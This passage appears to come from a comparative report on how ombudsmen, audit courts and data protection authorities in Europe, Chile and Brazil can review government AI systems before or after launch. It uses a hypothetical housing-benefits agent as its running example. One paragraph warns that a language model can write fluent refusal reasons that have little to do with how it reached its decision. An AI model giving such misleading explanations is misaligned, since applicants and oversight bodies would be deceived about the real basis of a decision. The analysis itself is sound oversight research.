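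So far, though, the chancellor has mostly examined systems that were already running, including automated decisions at the tax administration and at Kela, the social insurance institution. In 2023 his office held a workshop with the Danish Ombudsman on how to check automated decision-making in advance. The Nordic watchdogs still seem to be working out how to do this.

### Sweden and Estonia

The Swedish chancellor has a much smaller part in decisions before they take effect. The constitution places him under the government, and the 1975 act on his supervision covers public authorities and officials but not ministers. He advises the government on legal questions when it asks and defends the state against claims for damages, but he does not vet the cabinet's agenda. The main advance check on Swedish bills comes from the Council on Legislation, a panel of senior judges whose opinions the government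 may disregard. When supervising agencies, the chancellor looks mainly for systematic errors. He can criticise or prosecute, but he cannot clear a system for use.

Estonia's chancellor has a stronger power over a narrower subject. If she finds that a law or regulation conflicts with the constitution, she asks the body that passed it to correct it within 20 days. If it does not, she can ask the Supreme Court to strike it down, and the court's ruling is binding. She can also take a published law to the court before it enters into force. Neither the Finnish nor the Swedish chancellor can do this.

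However, she can go to court only over legislation. If Estonia passed a statute letting software refuse housing support without giving reasons, she could challenge it before the first refusal. If an agency started using an AI agent under the existing statute, she would have no new law to challenge and could only make recommendations, as an ombudsman does. She may attend and speak at cabinet sessions but, unlike the Finnish chancellor, has no constitutional duty to attend. Pöysti's annual report describes her office as active in supervising automation and AI.

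### The Danish Ombudsman's requirements for IT systems

Like ombudsmen generally, the Danish Ombudsman cannot issue binding orders. He developed his requirements for software through complaints and investigations, in which he had to say how ordinary administrative law applied when a computer did the work.

The basic rule, according to Motzfeldt (2024) in *An emerging new sub discipline within Danish Administrative Law Digital Administrative Law*, is that authorities must design and use IT systems in a way that supports compliance with the law, including the rules and principles that officials followed on paper. For example, Danish citizens may use a representative in their dealings with the authorities. They kept that right when forms moved online, but a form that accepts only the applicant's own login denies it in practice. Danish case law therefore calls on authorities to include a power-of-attorney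 function in self-service systems. If a system lacks one, the authority must provide another channel that a representative can use. The same principle applies to systems that citizens never see, and the Ombudsman published an opinion on the design of a file system as early as 2006.

This duty is called administrative law by design. According to *Developing Administrative Law into Handling the Challenges of Digital Government in Denmark*, it requires authorities to build the relevant statutes and the unwritten principles of administrative law into the design of their systems. They start with a second requirement, the good administration impact assessment. While a technology is still in development, the authority has to map all the legislation and principles that will apply to its use. Unlike the Canadian assessment, which covers how badly a system could hurt people, the Danish one identifies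 the legal duties the system will have to perform.

The Ombudsman expects an authority to work out early which kinds of case the system will handle and which rules govern each kind, and then to decide how the system will comply. The authority should also involve people who know administrative law at the decisive stages. Danish authorities had often neglected these steps. Some had to abandon systems they had already bought, at considerable cost, because using them would have broken basic rules on openness, documentation or personal data.

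For the housing agent, the mapping would turn legal duties into features. Applicants have a right to comment on important facts the agency obtained elsewhere, so the agent must be able to send them the income figures it found and wait for an answer. The agency must investigate each case properly, so the agent has to hand a claim to a caseworker when the records conflict. Applicants are entitled to guidance, so somebody has to answer their questions. The agency must give reasons, so a refusal letter has to set out the facts and the rule that decided the claim.

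Giving reasons is the hardest of these for a language model. A conventional program refuses a claim because a particular condition failed, and the refusal letter can quote that condition. A language model can write a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached the result. The letter would look compliant, and a lawyer reading the design documents might not notice the problem.

The approach rests on a long-standing Danish principle that administrative law is technology-neutral, meaning that its content stays the same whatever tool an official uses. This has the advantage that the duties apply to AI without a new statute. But *Danish Digital Design and the Gradual Erosion of Technology Neutral Administrative Law* (2024) describes digital systems as a challenge to legal concepts and to fundamental ideas of legal certainty. The Ombudsman's paper on the requirements is also dated.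 His office last updated it on 2 July 2018, according to the Danish Parliamentary Ombudsman's *Publications*, years before officials had access to general-purpose AI models.

Another weakness is that the authority has to understand its own system before it can work out how the law applies to it. Some Danish authorities had already lost knowledge and control of the systems in their own areas before AI agents existed. The housing agency would start in the same position.

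The requirements also do not oblige authorities to show the system to the Ombudsman, so an authority can skip the mapping without his noticing. The current Ombudsman, Christian Britten Lundblad, visited 10 municipalities in 2025 and expects to visit 20 a year in the coming years, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *2025 Annual Report available in English*. Even at the faster rate, he would need about five years to visit all 98 Danish municipalities, and there is no reason to think that software would be the main subject of every visit.

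### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, a regulation passed in 2024, applies in all four countries. It places most of its duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits, which covers the housing agent. A supplier can argue that a system is not high-risk because it only does preparatory work, but not if the system profiles people. An agent that assesses each applicant's finances arguably profiles them.

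Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. The agency must describe how and how often it will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, how it could harm them, how humans will oversee it and what the agency will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. A poor assessment might prompt questions, but the agency can launch the system without waiting for approval.

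Article 77 of the EU AI Act is its most useful provision for legality watchdogs. It lets national bodies that protect fundamental rights see the documents the Act requires for high-risk systems in sensitive areas such as benefits, when they need those documents for their work. If the documents are not enough to tell whether a system violates fundamental rights, the body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. An ombudsman or chancellor has these powers only if the member state's government puts the office on its list of such bodies. The European Commission's proposal to amend the Act would have sent document requests through the market surveillance authority, adding a step.

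A watchdog can request the file on a system only if it knows the system exists. The Act also helps a little with this by requiring public authorities to register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database before they start. An ombudsman's office could read the new entries every week, much as the Finnish chancellor reads cabinet papers. But it is not obliged to, and an agency's use of a system will not appear if the agency has wrongly decided that the system is not high-risk.

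Some parts of the Act come close to requiring prior approval. Article 5 bans the police from using live facial recognition and similar remote identification in public places, with narrow exceptions such as searching for abduction victims or preventing a terrorist attack. Even then, a court or an independent administrative authority with binding powers must authorise each use. In an emergency the police may start without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop at once and delete the results. Article 26 has a looser rule for police who use such a system to search recorded footage for a particular suspect or convict. They need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority with binding powers, either beforehand or within 48 hours, except when they are first identifying a possible suspect from verifiable facts linked to the offence.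 Both rules let an outsider stop the police, but they cover individual operations, not the purchase or launch of the system. Neither rule binds Denmark, which has an opt-out from EU police cooperation.

Under Article 60, a supplier that wants to test a high-risk system on real people before putting it into service must submit a plan to the market surveillance authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. This could apply to the housing agency itself, because a public body that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose legally becomes the supplier, with all of a supplier's duties. An agency that amended a cloud contract and switched the agent on might not realise this.

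Most of these duties are not yet in force. The ban in Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025. The duties on high-risk systems in areas such as benefits, including those in Article 27, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, few agencies will have had to write the documents that Article 77 gives access to.

Systems already in service on the starting date also get a longer grace period. The rules do not apply to them until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An agency that launches in November 2027 could therefore gain more than two and a half years, if updates to the model do not count as a significant design change.

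### The benefits agent in Finland and Denmark

In Finland, the chancellor's best chance to intervene is at the first stage, when the government needs legal authority. Since 2023, Finnish law has allowed an authority to decide a case automatically only if a person has written the processing rules in advance and either the case needs no individual judgement or an official has already exercised it. A general-purpose model does not work from such rules, so the plan to send letters that no official has read would need a new statute. The chancellor would see the bill, probably as a draft, and could ask who answers for the decisions and how applicants will learn the reasons.

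The agency can avoid needing a bill by having a caseworker approve every letter, because the agent then only drafts and an official formally decides. If the caseworker approves 300 letters a day, the applicant will hardly notice the difference, but the chancellor will have no bill to review.

He is unlikely to see the plan at a later stage either. The state budget passes through the plenary session, but a software add-on would be buried in an agency's running costs. He also has a general duty to supervise public procurement, but it targets recurring negligence rather than single purchases. Kela, which pays Finland's general housing allowance, answers to trustees appointed by parliament, and its IT decisions do not go to the cabinet.

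The chancellor could still act on his own initiative. He could hear about the trial on 500 applicants, demand the files and state his view before the national roll-out. This would take some luck, because he oversees every court and authority in the country, and in 2024 he opened 43 matters on his own initiative and made 17 inspection visits. If he found the trial unlawful, the agency would probably pay attention, because he can prosecute officials for serious breaches.

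In Denmark, the agency must start mapping the rules while the project is still a plan, whether or not an official signs the letters. But the Ombudsman would not routinely see the bill, the budget, the contract or the mapping. He would probably first hear of the project after launch, through a complaint from one of the 500 applicants or a newspaper story about them.

Once ombudsmen or chancellors look into a system, they can quickly test the agency by asking for its legal mapping. If the agency never made one, they can criticise it for that alone, without first working out how the model reached any particular decision.

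## Audit offices that can withhold approval for spending

An audit office with the power of prior approval has a stronger check on agencies than the Danish Ombudsman, because an agency needs the office's clearance before it can spend. The Ombudsman can tell an agency that its software breaks the law, but the agency can carry on using it. Portugal, Italy, Greece and Chile all have a version of prior approval, though it is unusual in Europe. *Portugal Raises Public Contract Spending Threshold to €10M, Speeding Up Infrastructure Projects* (The Portugal Post, 2026) reports that Portugal's minister for state reform named Greece, Italy and Belgium as the only other EU members that keep some form of it.

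### Portugal

Portugal's audit office, the Tribunal de Contas, is a court. The constitution makes it the supreme body for reviewing the legality of public spending, as Almeida notes in *O Tribunal de Contas e a Contratação Pública em Portugal*. Its prior approval is called the *visto prévio*, or prior visa. Public bodies must submit for this approval contracts for building works, goods and services that by law must be in writing, and acts that increase the public debt.

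An amendment in June 2020 raised the threshold for prior review by Portugal's Tribunal de Contas (Court of Auditors) from €350,000 to €750,000 before tax, according to *Alargamento da dispensa de fiscalização prévia pelo Tribunal de Contas*, a note by the law firm Morais Leitão. A second limit of €950,000 applies to the combined value of contracts that are connected or appear to be, which makes it harder for an agency to avoid review by splitting a purchase.

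The size of the contract also determines what the agency can do while it waits. Up to €950,000, the supplier can start work but the agency cannot pay. Above that, the contract normally has no effect until the court approves it, with an exception for real emergencies. The court has 30 working days to decide, not counting time spent waiting for the agency to provide more information. If it has not refused by the deadline, the contract counts as approved.

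The court can refuse approval on three grounds. The contract may be so defective that the law treats it as void. The agency may have no budget for it, or may be breaking a financial rule directly. Or the agency may have broken the law in a way that changed, or could have changed, the financial result, for example by setting tender conditions that discouraged a cheaper bidder. On the third ground, the court can instead approve the contract and tell the agency not to repeat the violation.

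If the court refuses approval, the contract loses its legal effect from the day the agency is notified. The supplier still gets paid for what it delivered before then, up to the contract price. The agency can appeal to a larger panel of the court, but no minister can override the refusal.

The court examined 1,848 cases worth €13.6 billion in 2025, according to Jornal Económico's *Valor controlado na fiscalização prévia sobe 18% num total de 13.600 milhões* (2026). Barros (2026), in *TdC*, puts the improper spending that the review prevented that year at €159.4 million, a little over 1% of the total. The average case was worth more than €7 million, so the review mostly covers roads, hospitals and large supply deals.

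Contracts for projects with EU money are one exception. Since late 2024, they have gone through a special version of the review, and Cuatrecasas' *New special public procurement measures* (2024) explains that they remain in effect while the court examines them. This is closer to review during use than to prior review.

The other is a new law on the court, which parliament approved on 21 October 2026. It exempts most contracts from the review. The government's bill set the limit at €10 million and also exempted larger contracts if the body had internal controls that included periodic audits, as Lusa's *Portugal* (2026) reported. Jornal de Negócios' *Deputados aprovam nova lei de organização e processo do Tribunal de Contas* (2026) gave the same figure after the vote. Yaktu's *Le Portugal relève à 7,5 millions d’euros le seuil de contrôle préalable* (2026), a machine-written digest, had given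 €7.5 million a week earlier. Both figures are at least ten times the old limit.

The new law also addresses the concern that an auditor cannot fairly judge spending it has approved. One section of the court will now do only prior review, a second will do all the auditing, and a third will decide on officials' financial liability and hear appeals. According to Alves (2026), in *Proposta de Lei que reforma Tribunal de Contas aprovada no Parlamento*, the aim is to separate the judges who approve from those who audit and those who punish. Dividing the work this way seems to be a fairly simple solution to the self-review problem, at least in an office large enough to divide.

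### Italy

Italy's Corte dei conti, also a court, carries out what Italian law calls preventive legality control. The main difference from Portugal is that many of the acts it reviews are not contracts. A 1994 law lists these acts, which include cabinet measures, ministers' general directives, senior appointments, and regulations that affect people outside the ministry. The list also covers state contracts above a value limit that follows the EU's procurement thresholds. For central government bodies, the threshold for services is €140,000, much lower than the one for building works.

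A magistrate of the court reads the act and puts questions to the ministry. If the answers do not settle the matter, a panel rules on it and gives written reasons. The court can object only on legal grounds, namely that the wrong authority signed the act, that the act breaches a statute, or that the ministry used its discretion for a purpose the law does not allow. Since a reform in 2000, the court has had 60 days, plus up to 30 more while it waits for answers, after which the act takes effect anyway.

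An act that the court refuses to register has no effect unless the cabinet resolves that it must go ahead for overriding reasons. The court then registers the act "with reservation" and informs parliament, so the act takes effect but ministers have to defend it politically. The cabinet cannot do this in a few cases, mainly when the spending exceeds the budget line or an appointment exceeds the authorised number of posts.

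In January 2026, Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Legge 7 gennaio 2026, n. 1* (2026) amended these rules and added a voluntary route. An official awarding a contract above the EU thresholds can now ask the court for an opinion, submit the contract for full control, or go ahead without either. According to L'Indipendente's *Corte dei conti, la riforma è legge* (2025), if the official asks and the court does not answer within 30 days, which it can extend to 90 at most, its silence counts as approval and protects the official from later liability. Because officials choose whether their own decisions are checked, cautious ones will probably use this route and reckless ones will not, although the protection may attract some reckless officials.

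### Greece

The Hellenic Court of Audit reviews contracts before they are signed. An agency runs its tender, chooses a winner and then sends the file to the court. Panels of judges review contracts worth more than €1 million before tax, while commissioners attached to the court check some smaller ones. The threshold for contracts with EU funding is €5 million.

The court has 30 days to review a contract after receiving the complete file. It looks for substantial legal defects in the procedure, so a missing signature that misled nobody should not block a contract, but an unlawful condition in the tender notice might. If the finding is negative, the agency may not sign. Any contract it signs anyway, or signs without submitting it for review, is void. The agency or the winning bidder can ask a higher chamber of the court to reverse the finding, but ministers cannot reverse it.

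Of the four systems, this one reviews contracts earliest, since Portugal's review usually begins after signature. But the agency has still decided what to buy and from whom before this system's review begins.

### Chile

In Chile the review covers government decrees and agency resolutions in general. The Comptroller General, who heads an office independent of the president, checks each one against the constitution and the law in a procedure called *toma de razón*. A decree has no force until it passes this review.

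Chile's comptroller's office decides by its own resolution which kinds of act are exempt from its prior review. Exemptions are necessary because Chilean agencies issue enormous numbers of routine resolutions. Purchases are exempt below certain values, which the office sets in a tax unit that follows inflation. These limits are lower when an agency buys without an open tender, and in recent years they have been at least several hundred thousand US dollars. Municipal resolutions do not go through the review, but regulations signed by the president do, whatever their cost.

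The office has 15 days to review an act, and the comptroller can extend this by another 15 for serious reasons. The office can clear the act, clear it with a written clarification of how officials must read it, or send it back as unlawful. Some urgent measures may take effect before they go to the comptroller.

If the comptroller objects that an act is illegal, the president can insist on it with the signatures of every minister. The comptroller must then let the act through and send the papers to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress. If the objection is that the act is unconstitutional, the president cannot insist and can only take the matter to the Constitutional Court, within ten days. Nor can the president insist on spending beyond constitutional limits. Presidents have hardly used the power to insist since Chile returned to democracy in 1990, perhaps because every minister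 must sign and so shares the blame.

The comptroller also gives legal opinions on what the law allows public bodies to do, and these bind the officials concerned. This power matters at least as much for software, and an opinion can be requested even when there is no contract. The main limit is that the office must not give opinions on questions that are before the courts.

### Suspension in Brazil

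Brazil required prior registration of government contracts until its 1967 constitution ended the practice. Its audit courts, which exist for the federation, the states and a few large cities, can now suspend a tender instead.

Under the 2021 procurement law, any bidder, contractor or member of the public can report an irregularity to the audit court, which can also act on its own initiative. The court can halt a tender immediately, sometimes before hearing from the agency, if it sees a risk of serious harm to public funds or the public interest, or a risk that its ruling would come too late to matter. It must then say how the public will get any essential goods or services in the meantime. The agency has ten working days to respond. The court has 25 working days from receiving the response to decide the case, and it can extend this once. The audit court of the city of São Paulo used this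 power to halt a tender for facial-recognition cameras.

The suspension is binding, but agencies don't have to send in their tenders routinely. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court confirmed in 2003 that audit courts may order such emergency measures, and in 2008 it rejected a state audit court's demand to receive tender notices routinely before publication. An audit court can still ask for a particular notice, but it depends on complaints, press reports and its own staff reading published tenders.

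Once the parties have signed a contract, however, the constitution initially reserves the power to stop it to Congress. If Congress and the government do nothing for 90 days, the audit court may decide. In practice, courts get some of the same effect by setting the agency a deadline to correct the illegality or by blocking payments.

### Offices that check only the total, or only afterwards

Some audit offices can block spending without examining what the money buys. New Zealand's Auditor-General is also the Controller, who checks every month whether departments have spent within the amounts and purposes parliament approved. If the Controller believes spending is unlawful, the office can order a stop to payments from a government bank account. In Ireland, the Comptroller and Auditor General releases money from the state's central account only when satisfied that parliament has authorised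 it.

These offices can block spending, but a very broad purpose is enough to get their approval. Money voted for "housing support and its administration" can be spent on caseworkers, paper, computers or an AI agent. The controller would stop the agency's spending if the voted money ran out, but would have no reason to notice that software had replaced people.

The head of the UK's National Audit Office likewise authorises the release of money to departments in bulk. Otherwise the office audits accounts and reports to parliament on economy, efficiency and effectiveness, and by statute it may not question the merits of policy objectives. Its reports can be damaging and lead to hearings before a committee of MPs, but they do not stop the activities they criticise. The auditor has qualified the benefits department's accounts every year since the late 1980s because of fraud and error in the payments,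 and the department has kept paying benefits, as it must.

The US Government Accountability Office can hold up a contract, but only when a disappointed bidder protests. If the bidder files in time, the agency must generally delay the award or suspend work while the office decides, which takes up to 100 days. The agency's leadership can override the delay by certifying urgent and compelling circumstances. The office's decision is a recommendation, which agencies nearly always follow. Protesters complain about how the agency scored the bids. Only companies with a direct economic interest can protest, so a claimant who expects the software to treat her unfairly cannot.

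### The offices compared

| Office | Must the case reach it? | Before launch? | Is the finding binding? | Remit | Who can overrule it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal, Tribunal de Contas | Yes, above the value limit | Before payment; before any effect for larger contracts | Yes | Contracts and debt | A higher panel of the same court |
| Italy, Corte dei conti | Yes, for listed acts and larger state contracts | Before the act takes effect | Yes | Cabinet acts, regulations, contracts | The cabinet, except mainly on budget limits |
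| Greece, Court of Audit | Yes, above the value limit | Before signature | Yes | Contracts | A higher chamber of the same court |
| Chile, Comptroller General | Yes, unless the act is exempt | Before the act takes effect, with exceptions for urgency | Yes | Decrees and resolutions of all kinds | The president with all ministers, on legality only |
| Brazil, audit courts | No | If somebody complains in time | Yes | Tenders, contracts, spending | The Supreme Federal Court |
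| New Zealand, Controller | Yes, as monthly totals | Rarely | Yes, for payments | Whether parliament voted the money | Parliament, by voting more |
| Ireland, Comptroller | Yes, as requests for funds | Yes, but it sees no individual system | Yes, for the release of funds | Whether parliament voted the money | Parliament, by voting more |
| UK, National Audit Office | No | Hardly ever | No | Accounts and value for money | Departments can decline its advice |
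| US, Government Accountability Office | Only if a bidder protests | Sometimes | The delay is; the finding is advisory | Procurement procedure | The agency's leadership |

The audit offices in the first four rows have far stronger powers than the ombudsmen. Referral is compulsory and comes with a deadline, and the office's decision is binding. But their remit is narrower than the ombudsmen's, since in Portugal and Greece it consists almost entirely of contracts.

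### The benefits agent in Portugal, Chile, Brazil and Britain

If the agent costs €0.50 in model fees for each claim it reads and drafts, and the agency handles 200,000 claims a year, the add-on costs €100,000 a year. The €0.50 figure is a guess, but tripling it would not change much.

In Portugal, the add-on costs far less than even the old €750,000 threshold. It also needs no second clearance if the agency treats it as an addition to a cloud contract that the court cleared years ago. The agency only has to send the addition to the court within 60 days of starting. EU procurement rules allow a small change to an existing services contract without a new tender, provided the change stays below both the EU threshold and 10% of the original price and does not alter the nature of the contract. Signing a new contract has also become easier, because the limits for awarding one directly, or after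 consulting a few suppliers, rose on 1 October 2026, according to RTP's *Nova lei da contratação pública entrou em vigor* (2026).

So the Tribunal de Contas would learn of the agent about two months after the first letters went out, if at all, and by then the 500 applicants in the trial would already have their decisions.

The Chilean comptroller would not review the purchase either, because it is too small, but could still consider whether the agent is legal in two other ways. If the president signs a regulation on automated decisions, it goes through *toma de razón* whatever the software costs, and the comptroller could refuse it because the housing statute requires an official to decide. Somebody could also ask the comptroller for an opinion on that question, and the agency's own lawyers might do so to protect themselves. If nobody asks and the agency's director instead signs an internal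 instruction, which is probably an exempt act, the agent starts without review.

Brazil's audit court cannot suspend a tender, because the agency did not hold one. The most likely complainant is a rival cloud company that wanted the business. It would argue that the agency should have run a competition, and if the complaint succeeded, the agency would run one, which the same agent might win. A housing charity could also complain and raise the treatment of applicants, but it would first have to hear about the amendment. Because the contract already exists, Congress now holds what would have been the court's strongest power.

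In Britain nobody outside government would have to approve anything. The auditor might select the project for a study a year or two later. The sum is far too small to affect the annual accounts, although wrong payments would eventually count towards the error rate. Yet Britain may be where the agent has the best legal basis. The Social Security Act 1998 already lets a computer make many of the minister's benefit decisions, as long as an official is responsible for running it. A reviewer there would have to concentrate on the reasons given for decisions, discrimination and accuracy, and no audit office has the job of approving a system on those grounds before launch.

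### What a price threshold misses

Price is a sensible trigger for checks on waste, because a bigger contract can waste more money. But it is a poor proxy for how software affects people. A €9 million contract for office laptops has no effect on housing claims, while a €100,000 software add-on could lead to thousands of them being refused.

The most familiar gap is work added to a contract later, and in Portuguese construction that gap has been large. Ribeiro (2026), in *Tribunal de Contas deteta 676 milhões de euros de obras públicas*, reports that public bodies added €676 million of work outside their original contracts between 2023 and 2025, compared with €592 million over the previous twelve years. The Portuguese court reviewed these additions after building had begun and struck out €114 million of them, about a sixth, for breaking legal or procedural rules, which suggests that they needed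 checking. Another 1,818 projects reported no additions, and the court assumed there were none. Software differs from construction, but additions to either kind of contract reach the court only when the buyer reports them.

Framework contracts create another gap. A central purchasing body agrees prices and terms with a set of suppliers, and agencies then place orders without running a full tender. A reviewer who examines the framework sees a price list that includes AI services. The order to use one of those services to handle housing cases comes later, from another body, and may be small. In the United States, a bidder generally cannot protest a civilian agency's order under such a contract unless the order exceeds $10 million or goes beyond what the contract covers.

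An agency that builds its own system may have no contract for an audit office to review. Its developers can download a free model, run it on servers the agency already owns and connect it to the claims database. The cost is staff time, which is part of the salary budget. Italy's Court of Audit might have reviewed the appointment of the agency's head of IT, but not the system.

The last gap is AI tools that cost agencies little or nothing. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their assistants to US federal agencies for $1. Free trials create the same gap, as do caseworkers who paste applicants' letters into public chatbots. Thousands of claims may already depend on a tool by the time its supplier raises the price and the contract is large enough for an audit office to review.

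Lower spending thresholds would bring some of the AI uses that now fall below them under review, but they would also cover many routine contracts, such as those for printers. Free tools would still escape review because there is no spending to approve.

### A lawful purchase and an unlawful use

If the agency bought the agent for the whole country for ten years at €12 million, the purchase would go to the Tribunal de Contas. The judges would ask whether the right official signed, whether the agency followed the proper procedure and whether the budget covers the cost, and the file could pass all three checks.

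None of those answers settles whether the agency may let the software decide claims. That depends on the housing statute, administrative law and EU data protection law. EU data protection law generally forbids decisions with legal effects that rest solely on automated processing, unless a law authorises them with safeguards or the person has agreed. It also depends on details that do not exist when the court reads the contract, such as the wording of the refusal letters and how many drafts each caseworker has to approve in a day.

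Portugal's audit court can refuse approval for a contract with an unlawful object, because such a contract is void. It might therefore block some purpose-built systems, for example if the contract promised a system that refuses claims with no official involved and the law plainly forbade that. But a contract for a general-purpose model will typically promise a number of licences, a level of service and a security standard. Any breach of the law comes later, from the instructions the agency writes, so the judges would find nothing unlawful in the contract.

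Approval may even make matters worse if people read too much into it. Clearance by Italy's court used to protect officials from claims of gross negligence only on the points the court had considered. A 2026 reform removed that limit. Italian lawyers are still working out how far the protection now extends, but an official with a cleared contract can at least argue that it covers the contract's consequences, including some the court never examined.

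The gap is much smaller if the reviewer gets a different document. Suppose a housing statute allowed software to decide claims only under a ministerial regulation naming the type of claim, the maximum sum and the route of appeal. Italy's court would receive that regulation whatever the software cost, and so would Chile's comptroller if the president signed it. Neither office would need any new power. Portugal's and Greece's courts would not receive it, because it would contain no spending for them to approve.

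## What happened when watchdogs examined government algorithms

The audit offices seldom see a document that describes how a system will affect people. Data protection authorities sometimes do, because EU law requires agencies to send them an assessment before starting some high-risk processing. Italy's authority used this procedure to stop a police system before it went live, probably the clearest success of a check before launch. In other cases, the check came after the government had paid for the system, or after hundreds of thousands of people had received demands for money they did not owe.

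### How prior consultation works

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an agency that plans risky processing of personal data must first write an impact assessment. If a high risk would remain even with safeguards, the agency must consult the data protection authority before it starts. The authority has eight weeks to reply, can take six more for complicated cases, and can pause the deadline while it waits for information. If it thinks the processing would break the law, it sends written advice.

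The authority can also ban processing, so an agency takes a risk by ignoring its advice. Silence from the authority does not count as approval, and the authority can still step in later. Prior consultation therefore falls between an advisory opinion and a binding one.

Police forces have their own rules under a 2016 directive, which gives the authority six weeks plus one month. The duty to consult is wider because it also applies when the type of processing is itself high-risk, such as when the technology is new.

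The housing agency would have to write an impact assessment, since its agent evaluates people's finances and makes decisions with legal effect. But it would have to consult the authority only if the assessment found that the risk remained high. If an official decided that caseworkers' checks reduced the risk to "medium", the agency would not have to consult the authority.

A stronger but little-noticed GDPR provision lets national law require public bodies to get the data protection authority's permission for processing personal data in the public interest. The regulation gives social protection as an example. An EU country could pass such a law now to require its authority's clearance before the benefits agent launches. The authority would apply data protection law, not the housing statute, but the two overlap because a public body can process personal data only if some law gives it a basis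 to do so.

### A police system that passed

Italy's interior ministry used the police version of the consultation procedure for CEREBRO, a platform that helps investigators find hidden assets. It collects data about a suspect from official databases and compares the person's property and bank transactions with their declared income. The data protection authority's opinion, *Provvedimento del 4 agosto 2025* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2025), describes the consultation step by step.

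The ministry sent its assessment on 17 June 2024. The assessment listed more than fifty security measures and rated the overall risk as low or very low, but the ministry asked for an opinion anyway because the technology was new. In September the authority's staff asked to see the ministry's agreements with the owners of the databases. They also asked how software could extract records automatically from the tax agency when those agreements forbade bots, and what part a human would play once the system had flagged somebody.

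The ministry answered that CEREBRO's reports had no direct effect on anyone, because a court decides whether to seize assets after hearing the defence. It added that officers would compare the extracted data with the originals, and that the investigations involved only a few hundred people a year. It defended the bots by saying that automatic extraction was the only method available, but that does not show whether the agreements allowed it.

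In July 2025 the staff told the ministry that the risk was still high and asked for two more changes. The assessment had to rule out mass collection of personal data from the open web and explain how people could see, correct and delete their records. The ministry sent a new version the next day. The authority approved it on 4 August, almost 14 months after the request.

The consultation seems to have changed the paperwork more than the software, since the ministry met the last objections overnight, probably by editing a document. The edits still have some value because they commit the police in writing to limits that the authority can enforce. But the consultation consisted of letters, documents and a meeting, so it could have missed an error in how CEREBRO calculates a suspicious gap between income and property.

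### SARI Real Time

The same ministry had fared worse with SARI, a two-part facial-recognition project it specified in 2016. SARI Enterprise compares a photograph of an unknown suspect with a police archive, and the authority accepted it in 2018. SARI Real Time uses cameras in a chosen area to compare every passing face with a watch list of up to 10,000 people, and alerts officers when it finds a match.

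On 16 April 2021 the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali gave a negative opinion on SARI Real Time, a facial recognition system that was not yet active. The ministry had said the system would delete the images immediately. According to the authority's *Riconoscimento facciale* (2021), this did not solve the problem, because finding one wanted person means processing the biometric data of everybody in the area, including people at political demonstrations. The authority called the design a form of indiscriminate mass surveillance.

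It also found no law among the ministry's documents that gave the police an adequate basis for the system. It said such a law would have to define when police may use the system and who can go on the watch list, set out what happens after a false match, and address how well the system works on people from ethnic minorities, without leaving users wide discretion.

The police did not switch on SARI Real Time. But the opinion came five years after the specification, when the ministry had already had the system developed. Prior consultation prevented the system's use but not the spending on it, because an agency must consult before it starts processing data, not before it buys anything.

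Parliament then gave the authority more power. Since the end of 2021, a moratorium has allowed police to install facial recognition in public places only if the authority gives a favourable opinion, according to the Hermes Center (2026), an Italian digital rights group. Courts and prosecutors exercising judicial functions are exempt. The moratorium was due to expire on 31 December 2025, but parliament extended it. For this one technology, Italy has had something close to clearance by an independent watchdog with a veto.

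Even so, the ministry ran another facial-recognition system at Rome's Olympic Stadium. IrpiMedia, an Italian investigative outlet, found that from 2021 to 2025 its cameras took seven photographs of every spectator who entered. The system kept the photographs with the ticket data for seven days so that police could search them if a crime occurred. In March 2025 the interior minister told the Senate that the system complied with privacy rules. Two months later the authority called for its suspension because it lacked an adequate legal basis. The authority had stopped the ministry's SARI Real Time with the same kind of objection, but this time the system had already been in use for four years.

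### The law that followed

An agency that lacks legal authority can request it. On 4 August 2026 Italy's cabinet approved a decree on police use of facial recognition. According to Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026), it allows live identification to prevent a specific and serious threat, such as a terrorist attack, and to find missing people or victims of crimes such as kidnapping. A public prosecutor authorises each use. In an emergency the police can start before requesting authorisation, as the AI Act allows, and the prosecutor has 24 hours from the request to decide.

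The police would have to build a separate watch list for each operation and delete it when the authorisation expires, which answers part of the authority's 2021 criticism. Other parts of the June draft answered it less well. The Rete per i Diritti Umani Digitali, a coalition of campaign groups, pointed out in its *Osservazioni e raccomandazioni nell’ambito del parere sull’A.G. n. 418* (2026) that the draft let the interior ministry set the minimum reliability of live systems by its own decree, although the threshold affects how many innocent people the software flags. The draft also required the police to consult the data protection authority before matching faces in recorded footage, but only to notify it after live use. The coalition thought this was backwards, since live use does harm that is harder to undo.

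The government changed its facial recognition decree in August, mainly to limit the use of data collected in public places and strengthen judicial control. The decree had still not taken effect by September, according to Zazoom's *Riconoscimento facciale il decreto del Governo tarda* (2026), a repost from the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore.

This outcome is fair in one sense, because the authority had said that the police needed a law, and elected politicians are supposed to decide whether they get one. But the government could also use that law to give the authority a smaller role, and the draft did so for the most intrusive use.

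### Three halts in São Paulo

In August 2022 the city of São Paulo published a tender for Smart Sampa, a network of 20,000 cameras with facial recognition. According to the tender notice, the cameras would recognise wanted people, number plates, lost objects and "suspicious attitudes". The city government, its audit court and a judge each halted the tender, but the project still went ahead.

The city announced its own suspension on 2 December 2022. *Prefeitura suspende contratação do Sistema Smart Sampa* (Palhares and Villela, 2023) reported that the city wanted to remove any doubt about the programme. A coalition of civil society groups had published a statement against Smart Sampa the month before. The municipal audit court also suspended the tender, so the pause may have been less voluntary than the city suggested. Brazilian audit courts often look for defects in the tender itself, such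 as a vague specification or a poor price estimate, so the court's suspension does not necessarily mean it thought the surveillance unlawful.

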